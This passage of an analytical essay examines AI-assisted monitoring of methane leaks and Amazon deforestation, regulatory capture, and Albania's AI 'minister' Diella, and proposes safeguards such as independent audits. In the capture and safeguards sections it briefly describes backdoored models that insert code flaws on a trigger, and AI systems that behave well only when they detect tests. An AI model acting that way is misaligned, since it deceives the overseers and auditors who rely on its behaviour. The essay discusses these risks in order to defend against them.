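The total effect is still small. Before the five most recent repairs, the repaired sources had emitted an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane. Humanity emits about 352 million tonnes a year, and under current laws that will rise to 369 million by 2030, according to a UN assessment described in Outlook Business' *Global Methane Progress Significant, Yet Faster Action Needed to Meet 2030 Targets*. More than 150 countries have pledged to cut emissions by 30 per cent, which would bring them to about 246 million tonnes a year.

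The AI is still useful. If it lets analysts find ten times as many leaks and operators repair the same 3 per cent of them, there will be ten times as many repairs. But the number of officials who have to trace each leak and chase the operator will not grow at the same rate. Raising the response rate from 13 to 80 per cent would multiply responses by about six without any new satellites, and UNEP evidently considers this more urgent than finding more leaks.

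### What did the responsive countries do differently?

A lack of money or expertise explains little of why some governments fail to act. Only four countries recently reached 80 per cent: Azerbaijan, Canada, Iraq and Libya. Iraq and Libya have been through years of war. The United States has far more engineers and regulators than either, yet it received 138 alerts in a year and answered none. Iran, Russia and China also answered none, according to *'Breakthrough' as Turkmenistan starts fixing 'mindboggling' methane mega-leaks*, a Guardian report carried by the Irish Examiner. Mexico answered all 23 of its alerts, but by August 2026 it had not completed a repair, and one of its offshore leaks was releasing 37 tonnes an hour. UNEP had confirmed a Mexican repair by November.

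Organisation seems to matter more. *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*, an International Energy Agency (IEA) guide that draws on countries that responded well, sets out a 30-day procedure. A named official receives the alert, grades its urgency and contacts the operator, within two days for the worst leaks. The operator then has ten days to find the source and repair it or plan a repair. The official checks the result and reports back to UNEP. The IEA also advises governments to give that official clear legal authority to make an operator answer and act, because the guide itself is not binding.

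UNEP offered countries more help with this in June 2026, and four reached the mark within five months. That is encouraging, but governments that already meant to act are the most likely to accept help. Canada, for instance, co-leads the international pledge to cut methane.

Turkmenistan is a more revealing case because it seemed unlikely to cooperate. It is an authoritarian state whose officials used to ignore leaks because it had so much gas to spare. In 2023 the Guardian reported that it had more very large leaks than any other country, and that methane from its two main fields had warmed the planet more in 2022 than all of the United Kingdom's carbon emissions. Sources in the country told the newspaper that this scrutiny was the "critical step" in getting the government to talk to foreign partners. Turkmenistan joined the methane pledge that December, fixed its first leak in November 2024,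 and has now stopped eight.

The Guardian is not a neutral judge of its own influence, and its sources are anonymous, but the order of events fits their account. Trade may also have helped. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Turkmenistan Methane Emissions Under Scrutiny After 192 UN Alerts* (2026), European importers with newer contracts must show from January 2027 that their gas comes from producers under methane oversight equivalent to the EU's, and from August 2030 the gas must meet a methane limit. The Turkmen government has asked about these rules. For now they put little pressure on Turkmenistan, because most of its exports go to China and there is no pipeline that could carry large volumes to Europe.

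Eight repairs are also few for a country that received 192 alerts in a year. Emissions from Turkmenistan's largest leaks grew by more than 15 per cent a year between 2020 and 2023. In March 2026, bne IntelliNews' *Data on super-polluting plumes show Turkmenistan's joining of Global Methane Pledge* reported that Turkmen sites still dominated a list of the world's 25 worst. Even successful responses can be slow. Progres.Online's *UNEP highlights reaction to methane emissions in Turkmenistan* reports that satellites detected one leaking pipeline several times between July 2024 and June 2025 before the state gas company traced the leak and found that the pipe had worn out.

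### Why detection needs a penalty

The ten-country game from the start of this discussion explains why monitoring achieves so much in some places and so little in others. Each country saves 0.7 by not paying its share. Suppose monitors catch a country that doesn't pay with probability *p*, and it then loses *F*. On average cheating costs it *p* × *F*, so a country that cares only about its average result will pay when

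*p* × *F* > 0.7

If monitors catch one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed 7 to deter cheating, but if they catch nine in ten, about 0.78 is enough. Full cooperation is worth only 2 to each country, so a country facing a fine of 7 would leave the treaty instead, much as Canada left Kyoto. It might well pay 0.78 to stay in. Better detection can therefore make an unenforceable agreement enforceable.

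With no penalty, the expected fine, *p* × *F*, is zero however good the satellites are. A fine of 0.5 would also be too small to deter anyone, even if monitors caught every cheat.

The formula also assumes that somebody always acts on what the monitors find. If only some findings lead to action, *p* becomes the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that a finding leads to action.

| Chance of detection | Chance of follow-up | Chance of being penalised | Penalty must exceed |
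|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 7 |
| 90% | 13% | 12% | 6 |
| 90% | 80% | 72% | 0.97 |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 0.78 |

The 13 and 80 per cent figures are UNEP response rates, used here for illustration. A response is not a penalty, so the real situation with methane is worse than the table suggests. But the second row shows that even excellent detection can do little for a treaty when follow-up is poor.

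False alarms also weaken deterrence. If monitors wrongly accuse one honest country in five, cheating raises a country's risk of being penalized by only 70 percentage points instead of 90, so the penalty must exceed 1 rather than 0.78 to deter cheating. Analysts at UNEP check every AI detection, which slows the system down, but a government that received false alerts about rocks and rooftops would soon have a good excuse to ignore all alerts.

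Some leaks don't fit this model because the repair pays for itself. The company then gains nothing by refusing and may need only an alert. Some of the 46 repairs were like this, with workers closing the leak on the spot. Monitoring without penalties will probably lead to these easy repairs but few others.

### Satellites and fines in the Amazon

Brazil has tested monitoring combined with penalties for much longer. In 2004 its space research institute, INPE, introduced DETER, which compared satellite images of the same place on different dates. Where forest had disappeared, it sent the location to Ibama, the federal environmental police. DETER did not depend on modern AI, so the results concern monitoring in general, but as with methane, officials received alerts based on satellite images.

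The difference is that the official could punish the clearing, nearly all of which was illegal. Ibama's officers could fine the person responsible, place an embargo on the land that blocked access to farm credit, and seize or destroy equipment. Offenders seldom paid their fines, so the other penalties probably hurt more. But officers could seize or destroy equipment only if they arrived while it was still there. Before DETER, they relied on informants and a telephone hotline and often arrived after the clearing was over. Faster alerts therefore increased both the chance of a penalty and its severity.

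The rate of deforestation fell by nearly 85 per cent in less than a decade. Brazil also created new protected areas in those years, and prices for beef and soya changed, so the fall alone doesn't show that monitoring worked. Officers go where people are clearing forest, so simply comparing places with many fines and places with few doesn't show whether fines work either. Such a comparison finds that they make practically no difference.

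Assunção, Gandour and Rocha (2023), in *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon*, used cloud cover to get around this problem. DETER could not detect clearing through clouds, so Ibama received no alerts from cloudy municipalities and sent fewer officers there, regardless of how much forest was being cleared. Using data on 521 municipalities from 2006 to 2016, they tested whether those that were unusually cloudy one year lost more forest the next. They adjusted for rainfall and temperature, which might affect clearing directly, and for clouds that hid land from the separate satellite survey that measured deforestation.

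Cloudier years brought fewer fines, and then more deforestation. Assunção and colleagues estimate that increasing monitoring and enforcement by half reduces deforestation in a municipality by 25 per cent. Their earlier working paper, *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (2019), estimated a larger effect. It found that halving enforcement would raise deforestation by 44 per cent, which in the same model implies that increasing enforcement by half would cut deforestation by about 31 per cent.

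Cloud cover comes close to an ideal experiment on detection because it changed visibility while the law, the agency and its powers stayed the same. The study also found no sign that enforcement pushed clearing into neighbouring municipalities. Deforestation fell there too, perhaps because people heard about the raids. The study could not separate the effect of fear of punishment from the effect of losing machinery, which also reduces clearing.

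The working paper also simulated what would have happened under weaker policies. With no monitoring or enforcement, Brazil would have lost 338,000 square kilometres of forest in the period, almost five times the actual loss. With enforcement at the level of 2002 to 2004, before DETER, it would have lost 279,000. I would not put much weight on these totals, because they rest on the older estimate and extend it far beyond the changes that a few extra clouds can cause. But this uncertainty hardly matters for the policy, because the costs are so low. INPE and Ibama's entire budgets totalled $685 million a year, or about 70 cents for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions avoided. If the true effect were only a fifth as large, the cost would still be around $3.50 a tonne.

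### The satellites stayed and the government changed

Clouds limited what Ibama could see but did not change its powers. Political decisions later weakened those powers while Ibama could still see as much as before. Jair Bolsonaro, who became president in January 2019, disputed INPE's deforestation figures and dismissed its director that August. A decree added a conciliation stage that left many new fines pending, and the government's first budget proposal for 2020 would have cut spending on environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. Climate Policy Initiative warned in *Brazil Knows What To Do To Fight Deforestation* (2019) that such a cut could raise deforestation by 45 per cent, a figure based on the working paper's model.

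Satellite alerts continued, but INPE's annual surveys show that forest loss rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in the year to July 2018 to about 13,000 in the year to July 2021. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva returned to the presidency in January 2023 and revived the old action plan, and by the year to July 2025 the loss had fallen to about 5,800.

This is weaker evidence than the cloud study. Deforestation had been rising slowly since its low of about 4,600 square kilometres in 2012, well before Bolsonaro took office, and crop prices and the pandemic may have contributed to the later changes. Still, it roughly doubled and then halved under the same monitoring system, as the formula predicts if *F* falls sharply and then recovers while the chance of detection stays high.

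### Is politics the real obstacle?

A sceptic could reasonably conclude that AI monitoring addresses the wrong problem. The American officials who ignored 138 alerts already had the information, and so did the Brazilian government in 2021. UNEP's executive director, Inger Andersen, said of the methane alerts that "inaction is not an oversight — it is a choice". If she is right, more detailed data on methane leaks will not make governments and companies act.

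O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They blame social and environmental damage on an economic system built around endless growth, and expect AI developed within that system to serve the same goal. Better technology, they argue, is not enough without social change. They discuss AI as a whole, not leak detection in particular, but the argument easily extends to it. A company that lets gas escape because stopping the leak would interrupt production still has that incentive after it receives an alert.

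They also warn about rebound, where a more efficient economy uses its savings to produce and consume more. Over 20 years, a tonne of leaked methane warms the planet about as much as 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while burning it produces only 2.75 tonnes. So even if a company sells all the gas it saves by repairing a leak, and its customers burn it in addition to what they already used, the repair keeps about 97 per cent of its climate benefit over that period. Rebound is a much stronger objection to AI that makes oil drilling or cattle ranching cheaper than to AI that finds leaks.

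O'Neill and colleagues have the stronger case on incentives, but that doesn't make monitoring useless until the economy changes. Their proposals include caps on resource use, and nobody can enforce a cap without measuring that use. Most enforcement, including of treaties, starts with finding out who broke the rule.

Public monitoring data can also give power to people whom the polluter does not control, such as a foreign newspaper, a bank, a gas importer or an opposition party. A government that controls every inspector in the country can keep a leak secret from them, but it cannot stop satellites from observing the site. The EU could not set a methane limit for imported gas if it had to take exporters' word for their emissions. UNEP publishes which governments respond to the alerts they receive, and it is planning an index that would let buyers compare the methane emissions of different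 supplies of oil and gas. In the formula, these outsiders provide an *F* that the polluter's own government will not. Forethought's confidential audits could not give outsiders this power, because outsiders would never see the data.

Bolsonaro's quarrel with INPE also suggests that its deforestation figures mattered politically. He would have had little reason to dismiss the man who published them if he had thought they had no effect. The figures did not protect the forest while he was in office, but they let Brazilians and foreign governments see each year what was happening. That must have made his policy harder to defend, though nobody can say how much it contributed to the policy's reversal.

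Monitoring helps outsiders put pressure on a polluter, however, only if they have leverage and a reason to use it. Turkmenistan might one day want European customers, which would give Europe some leverage. The United States has a large market of its own, so it has less to fear from a bad entry in a UN database. China buys most of Turkmenistan's exported gas, but it does not respond to alerts about its own emissions, so it is unlikely to press Turkmenistan to do better. For the largest polluters, the only people with enough leverage may be their own voters and courts.

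Researchers could test this better by borrowing the Brazilian method. Clouds also obstruct the instruments that find methane, so researchers could check whether operators repair leaks sooner at sites that happened to have clear skies. That would separate the repairs that alerts caused from those that would have happened anyway. Researchers could also compare countries where officials can order operators to act with countries where officials can only ask. This comparison would be less reliable, but it would show whether legal authority matters as much as the IEA thinks.

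Many slow threats cannot be seen from above. A methane plume or a cleared field has a location and usually an owner, but an unnecessary course of antibiotics leaves at most a pharmacy record, and often not even that. AI could search those records for doctors who prescribe far more than their colleagues, but somebody would first have to collect them, and many countries still do not even report resistance to the WHO. Detection is therefore still an obstacle for drug resistance, and better monitoring would give governments information they lack, though they would still have to decide what to do about the doctors it identified.

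## Could the interests to be restrained take control of the system?

Polluters have reason to influence an official who can fine them, and the same reason to influence an AI system that helps decide whom to fine. This kind of capture is an old problem with human regulators. The theory about it carries over well to AI systems, though most of it is decades older than they are.

### Five firms against ten million people

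The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group with a lot at stake per member often beats a large group with more at stake in total. Suppose a rule against pollution costs five firms $100 million each and saves ten million people $100 each in medical bills. In total, the firms lose $500 million and the public gains $1 billion.

Now suppose that every $1 million of lobbying lowers the rule's chance of surviving by 2 percentage points, and that money spent defending the rule works equally well. A firm that spends $1 million cuts its expected loss by $2 million, so it has a good reason to spend. If every citizen gave $1 to the defence, the $10 million would raise the rule's chance of surviving by 20 points, which is worth $20 to each of them. But one citizen's dollar raises it by only two millionths of a point, which is worth $0.000002 to that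 citizen, too little to justify even the effort of reading about the rule.

The firms have a collective action problem too, because each would rather let the other four pay the lobbyists. If $1 million bought only half a point, it would be worth $500,000 to the firm that spent it and $2.5 million to all five together, so no firm would spend the money alone. Five firms can get around this by founding a trade association and splitting the bill, which ten million people can rarely do. When a threat is slow, many of the people with the most to gain are also not yet born.

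In 1971 another economist, George Stigler, used similar reasoning to argue that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. In one test, he found that American states in the early 1930s allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways faced less competition from trucks because their average journeys were longer. Many of the industries he wrote about wanted more regulation, as long as it kept rivals out.

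Rules like the one above do pass, although the arithmetic, taken literally, implies that they hardly ever would. The political scientist James Q. Wilson pointed out that politicians, journalists and campaigners can build careers on defending the public against an industry, which helps explain the American laws on car safety and clean air. But these advocates tend to move on after winning, while the firms keep lobbying for as long as the rule costs them money.

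This reasoning makes capture seem so natural that people often allege it without proof. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argue that anyone who alleges capture should show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended and caused this shift. Apparent favouritism can arise without capture. For example, large, established companies tend to get their drugs approved faster than newcomers, but Carpenter showed with a mathematical model in 2004 that a regulator free of capture could produce the same pattern, partly because it knows more about companies it has dealt with before.

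Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, a rule still does some good. For example, if lobbying halves both the cost and the benefit of the pollution rule, the firms pay $250 million and the public gains $500 million. Under strong capture, people would be better off with no rule at all. Finding that an industry has influenced an AI system is therefore not in itself a reason to scrap the system.

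### Where an AI system is exposed

An industry that wants to influence an AI system can target its objective, its data, its supplier, the officials who interpret its outputs and hear appeals, or whoever has the power to ignore it or switch it off. The objective may be the easiest to change, since altering a few words can be enough.

The chatbot Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how quickly an owner can change what an AI system says. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and by the next day Grok was answering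 low birth rates. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and reported in September that xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them.

The change in May was so clumsy that users noticed it within hours, but a change to a system that advises governments could be far harder to see. When the benefits in the ten-country game were delayed by forty years, prevention was worth its cost at a discount rate of 2 per cent but not at 3. Raising the system's rate from 2 to 3 would therefore switch its recommendation from prevention to doing nothing. An industry could bring about that change by paying respectable economists to argue for 3, without bribing anyone or tampering with software. Because other economists sincerely believe in 3, capture would be hard to prove to Carpenter and Moss's standard.

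Somebody can also falsify the system's data without changing its objective. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. An AI model trained on the test results would have rated all of them clean.

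Government officials also tamper with measurements. Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu reported in 2022 that when China replaced local officials' air pollution readings with automatic monitors, recorded levels of particles immediately rose by 35 per cent, which suggests that officials had been reporting cleaner air than people were breathing. Automation clearly helped, and made cheating harder to hide, but did not end it. Officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton into the new sensors, and in 2017 a court jailed several of them.

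### The supplier's own interests

The supplier of an AI system may have more influence over it than anyone else, because the supplier trains and updates the model and can build in behaviour that nobody else knows about. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A dishonest supplier could in principle use the same technique to make a model lenient when it checks one company's accounts. No one has documented a case of this in a government system, though well-hidden behaviour of this kind would be hard to detect.

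AI companies also have political interests, and the money involved has grown quickly. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections. It launched with more than $100 million in commitments and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees for state elections. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI rules.

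Olson would have expected a few companies with billions at stake to spend like this. The spending alone does not prove capture. It went to opposing sides, and winning an election campaign gives a company much less power than controlling a regulator. The spending also mainly concerned AI regulation, which has little to do with fisheries or antibiotics. The concern for AI-assisted coordination is that a company which helps elect the politicians who choose the system's supplier may find it easier to become that supplier and to keep the contract after a bad audit.

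A supplier can also be one of the interests the system is meant to restrain. For example, xAI has powered its Memphis data centre partly with gas turbines, and any large AI company would gain from lenient limits on data centre emissions. A climate ministry that hired one of these companies to recommend emissions limits would be asking a polluter for advice. Ministries already consult oil companies, but they know that those companies have a stake in the limits, whereas they may overlook an AI supplier's stake.

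### Who interprets the output, and who can switch it off?

Even if nobody tampers with a system, its output can do harm when the organisation that owns it also decides what the output means. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly because accounting software called Horizon showed money as missing. Horizon, which was not AI, had serious faults, but the Post Office insisted that it was sound and brought most of the prosecutions itself. Courts presumed that a computer worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't, and the defendants could not get the records that would have contained such evidence. No judge ruled against the software until 2019. A regulator that both ran an AI system and heard appeals against its findings would have much the same incentive to trust it.

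A government can defeat a monitoring system without corrupting its measurements, by ignoring its findings or shutting off its source of data. Brazil's satellites went on finding illegal clearing in the Amazon after its government had weakened enforcement. In 2025 the White House proposed a budget that would have ended two NASA missions that measure carbon dioxide from orbit, although both instruments were working. An industry with allies high enough in government will usually prefer these methods to tampering with data, since they require no technical skill and are generally legal.

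### Albania's AI minister

Albania has tried to use AI against corruption in public contracts, where insiders had strong reasons to resist it. A few companies gain millions from each rigged contract, while every taxpayer loses a little. Slow, diffuse threats can divide gains and losses in a similar way, although this kind of corruption is not one of them.

Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the government's digital services, launched a chatbot called Diella in January 2025 to help people use the government's website. El País (Uruguay)'s *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* reports that Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister and promised that public tenders would become completely free of corruption. Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030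 and needs to reduce corruption to do so. Opposition politicians disrupted the parliamentary session, which ended after 25 minutes, but the cabinet's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025).

Rama's argument was about capture. He calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody who awards contracts knows somebody who wants one, and he argues that technology has no friends and fears no reprisals. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that he also told critics he was not delegating final decisions to Diella. If so, Diella would be an adviser in the terms used here, despite having the title of a decider.

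Three months later, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced a case against the director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that had built it. They accuse the two of breaking the rules on equal treatment in tenders and of taking part in a structured criminal group. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, that connected the case to Diella. According to the prosecutors, senior officials rigged tenders for a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

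The most serious allegation concerns a technology entrepreneur whose company had filed complaints against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. He says that in August 2025 men in a car with a police siren seized him, put a hood over his head, threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints, and let him go when he agreed. Prosecutors suspect that the group that profited from the tenders organised the kidnapping, according to *OCCRP*, 24 Ore's longer Albanian-language account of the investigation.

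No court has convicted anyone in the case, and OCCRP reported in August that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused. The former director disputes the prosecutors' reading of her dealings with one of the businessmen involved. In a television interview in May, she said that officials need contacts to get work done and that such contacts do not amount to criminal liability (Vox News, *Contacts cannot be converted into criminal liability*, 2026). Gazeta Shqip's *Mirlinda Karçanaj shkon në SPAK* reported in October that the High Court had since replaced her house arrest with a travel ban and a requirement to report twice a month. AKSHI and the government did not answer OCCRP's questions.

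Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País (Uruguay) reports no sign that anyone used the platform itself for wrongdoing. A story that Diella had taken a bribe of 14 bitcoins began as a joke on a Croatian satirical website, and a Russian propaganda network then republished it as news, according to *How “Diella” Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026).

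There may not be much of a system to capture yet. A year after Diella's appointment, the head of Albania's procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications. An IT expert told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. The Albanian case therefore cannot show whether an AI procurement system would resist corruption, but it does show that a government can give the job of building one to an agency that later becomes a suspect, with no safeguard in the design against that agency being dishonest.

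Prosecutors suspect AKSHI's leaders of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*, and they accuse others of forcing competitors to drop their appeals. An AI that only scored the bids would have missed both. If somebody writes the criteria to fit one company, that company deserves the highest score, and once a frightened competitor has withdrawn its complaint, the file contains no objection to consider. Diella may have no relatives, but the people who write its criteria and the people who complain to it do, and they can still be influenced or threatened.

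On 8 October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge by thirty-nine opposition members of parliament to the presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up a virtual minister. It did not rule on the merits, so whether the arrangement is lawful remains undecided. The court published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* reports the court's finding that Diella is a platform without legal personality and not a member of the cabinet. The court also found that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace an official's powers, and that officials remain responsible for how they use it. Two judges dissented, arguing that the court should have heard the case in full because a minister has to be a human being who can answer politically and legally for decisions.

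The ruling settles whom the police would arrest if Diella helped a fraud, which was the opposition's best question. But it leaves the final decision with the officials whom Diella is supposed to keep honest. A corrupt official could ignore Diella's warnings, or cite its approval when convenient. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition politician who chairs parliament's committee on EU affairs, told El País that AI in a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuse. Rama did little to reassure such critics when he said of Diella at a conference in Berlin, half joking, "She is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father", according to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

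### Is it easier to capture a person or a machine?

Human regulators set a low standard for resisting outside influence in some respects. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An AI system has no career to consider and nobody can kidnap it, so Rama is right that it closes off some of the usual ways to influence a regulator.

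However, human institutions have a protection that software lacks. Anyone who wants to corrupt a large agency thoroughly has to win over or frighten many people, any of whom may refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. Someone corrupting an AI system may only need to reach the few people who can change its instructions, because every copy will then follow the new ones. Such concentrated control could also help a small group seize power, which is a danger beyond ordinary capture.

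Centralisation makes this problem worse in one way and better in another. Suppose a hundred regional authorities each set a fishing quota, and a looser quota is worth $5 million to the industry in each region. The alternative is one AI system that sets all hundred quotas.

| | One of a hundred authorities | One shared AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the industry gains by capturing it | $5 million | $500 million |
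| What capturing it costs | $8 million | $200 million |
| Industry's profit from capture | −$3 million | $300 million |
| Its share of a $50 million audit budget | $500,000 | $50 million |

The shared system is 25 times harder to capture than an authority, but it is the only one worth capturing. The last row shows a possible advantage of the shared system. Half a million dollars pays for a few inspectors in each region, while $50 million would pay for a very thorough examination of a single system. If that raised the cost of capturing it above $500 million, the shared system would be the safer choice.

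The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how honest the authorities are to start with. If capturing one costs only $4 million, the industry will profit from capturing all hundred one at a time, so the capture of a shared system would do little additional harm.

A shared system can set fewer loose quotas on average and still be more likely to set them all too loose at once. If each of a hundred separate authorities independently has a 10 per cent chance of being controlled by the industry, about ten quotas will be too loose in a typical year, and there is practically no chance that all of them will be. If the shared system has a 5 per cent chance, only five quotas will be too loose on average, but all hundred will be too loose about one year in twenty. The separate authorities are safer where fish from healthy regions can restock the others, even though the industry controls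 them more often. The shared system's lower average matters more where the regions share no fish and each stock can recover on its own from a bad year.

### Which safeguards hold up?

One remedy is to use rival systems from different suppliers and act only on what most of them recommend. If three systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least two are compromised is 2.8 per cent. But if all three rely on the same government data, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody corrupts it, the chance of a compromised majority rises to about 7.7 per cent. Most of the danger then comes from the data, and a fourth or fifth system would hardly reduce it.

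Models from rival companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. They studied honest mistakes, but a tender or a set of accounts written to deceive one model may well deceive its competitors too. Rival systems would be more useful if different parties chose them, so that a fishers' union, a conservation group and a ministry could each run its own and argue about the differences in the results.

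Openness helps outsiders catch changes but does not prevent them. After the incident in May 2025, xAI began to publish Grok's system prompts. When Grok started praising Hitler that July, outsiders could see that its instructions had recently gained a line about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, but Grok had already published the posts. Published code also reveals little about a language model's behaviour. That behaviour, including the hidden trigger in Hubinger's model, depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read like a rulebook.

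A simple published formula is much easier to check. The rule that Koster and colleagues extracted from their AI manager fits on one line, and anybody with the records could recalculate every share. Where such a rule performs nearly as well as the AI, its resistance to capture is a strong reason to prefer it. Publishing the rule would not protect the records, and people could still lobby to change its exponent, but they would have to do so in public.

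Outside audits have the best evidence behind them, though it comes from an experiment that did not involve AI. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings, and later tied their pay to accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

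Neither the supplier of an AI system nor the agency that uses it should choose its auditor. In Albania, the auditor would have to be independent of AKSHI and preferably of the prime minister's office. The auditor could slip invented tenders into the system, some with criteria written to suit one bidder, and count how many the system flagged.

However, an AI system might behave well only in tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. Researchers have found that language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Invented tenders should therefore look exactly like real ones, and auditors should recheck a random sample of real decisions. They would also need to confirm that the version they examined is the one in use, since a company can change a system's answers overnight, as xAI did with Grok.

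Outsiders can also use AI to check an institution's claims against its own records, without relying on officials to run the system. In 2016 Brazilian volunteers built a program called Rosie that compared congressmen's expense claims with public records and posted the suspicious ones online. One congressman paid back the cost of 13 meals claimed for a single day. The volunteers could not force other members to repay, but they could embarrass them publicly without needing permission from Congress.

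A similar program might have flagged suspicious suppliers at AKSHI. Tirana Times reports that very high profits were typical of companies that won the agency's contracts, and that one of them made almost €11 million on revenue of nearly €18 million. Some software companies are that profitable, so this doesn't prove rigging, but a program that compared contracts with company accounts could have put these suppliers at the top of a list for investigators. It could also have flagged one company that abandoned complaints against a dozen tenders, which is odd enough to ask about. Someone outside the agency would have had to ask, and with a former deputy director of the Tirana police among the accused, that person would have had to choose carefully whom to tell.

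The remaining proposal is to search rules for weaknesses before adopting them. Forethought's "charter tech" would do this for treaties and constitutions, and in 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme proposed a tool to look for loopholes in tax law. The worry is that the regulated firms will run the same tool. A loophole in the pollution rule is worth $100 million to each of the five firms, probably more than the ministry's entire drafting budget.

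The ministry does have the advantage of going first, because it can close loopholes before the rule takes effect and leave the firms only those it missed. That advantage shrinks as models improve and the firms use newer ones to search the same rule. It would help if the ministry also searched the rule regularly after adoption, provided it can amend the rule quickly. If every amendment needs the consent of parties who benefit from the loophole, as under the Kyoto Protocol, finding it earlier achieves little.

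None of these safeguards protects against a government that ignores the system or switches it off. Removing the off switch would be reckless, because the public needs it if somebody captures the system. Albania's Constitutional Court requires that institutions be able to suspend an AI system when there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin*. A law can make use of the switch conspicuous. It could require officials to publish every suspension and every rejected recommendation, with a reason and the responsible official's name, and give competitors and journalists the right to challenge these decisions in court. That would not stop a government with a secure majority and no shame, but it would make it politically harder for other governments to override the system. It would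 also give ordinary citizens, for whom following the matter is worth a fraction of a cent, a short list to check instead of ten thousand tenders.

Albania could still adopt most of these safeguards, because it has barely finished drafting Diella's specifications. It could publish them, move the system out of AKSHI, open the tender data to outside programs and let someone outside the government choose the auditor. Each step would reduce the government's control over the system, so taking them would be better evidence that it intends to keep its promise of incorruptible tenders than any speech the avatar gives in parliament.

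## How much authority could such a system safely hold?

Albania's officials can ignore Diella, an AI adviser, because its advice isn't binding. Giving an AI system more authority makes it harder to ignore, which is useful when governments keep delaying action on a threat, but also makes the effects of its mistakes harder to avoid.

### Advising and brokering

An AI adviser helps most with detection. It could show a health minister which districts are running out of working antibiotics, and keep doing so for every later minister. The minister who acts on the advice is responsible for the result, as with advice from a civil servant. That is fair only if the minister could have reached a different conclusion, so the ministry still needs people who can question a forecast. While those people are there, the ministry can easily end the arrangement by cancelling the contract and having its own epidemiologists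 take over.

A broker helps governments reach agreement. The governments that sign a brokered treaty are responsible for its terms, and the software's supplier should be responsible for leaks and favouritism, under a contract that states this. Any government can leave the negotiations before it signs. After signing, it is bound as it would be by any other treaty, even if everyone has stopped using the software.

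A broker also has some power because it chooses which deals the parties see. Suppose two countries could accept a plan that gives them 3 points each, or one that gives 5 to one country and 1 to the other. Both countries would do better under either plan than with no deal. If the broker proposes only the second plan, the country that gets 1 will probably sign, and may never learn of the first. Parties can protect themselves by asking for several plans or using a second broker.

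Neither advice nor brokering removes the temptation to leave the cost to others.

### Deciding

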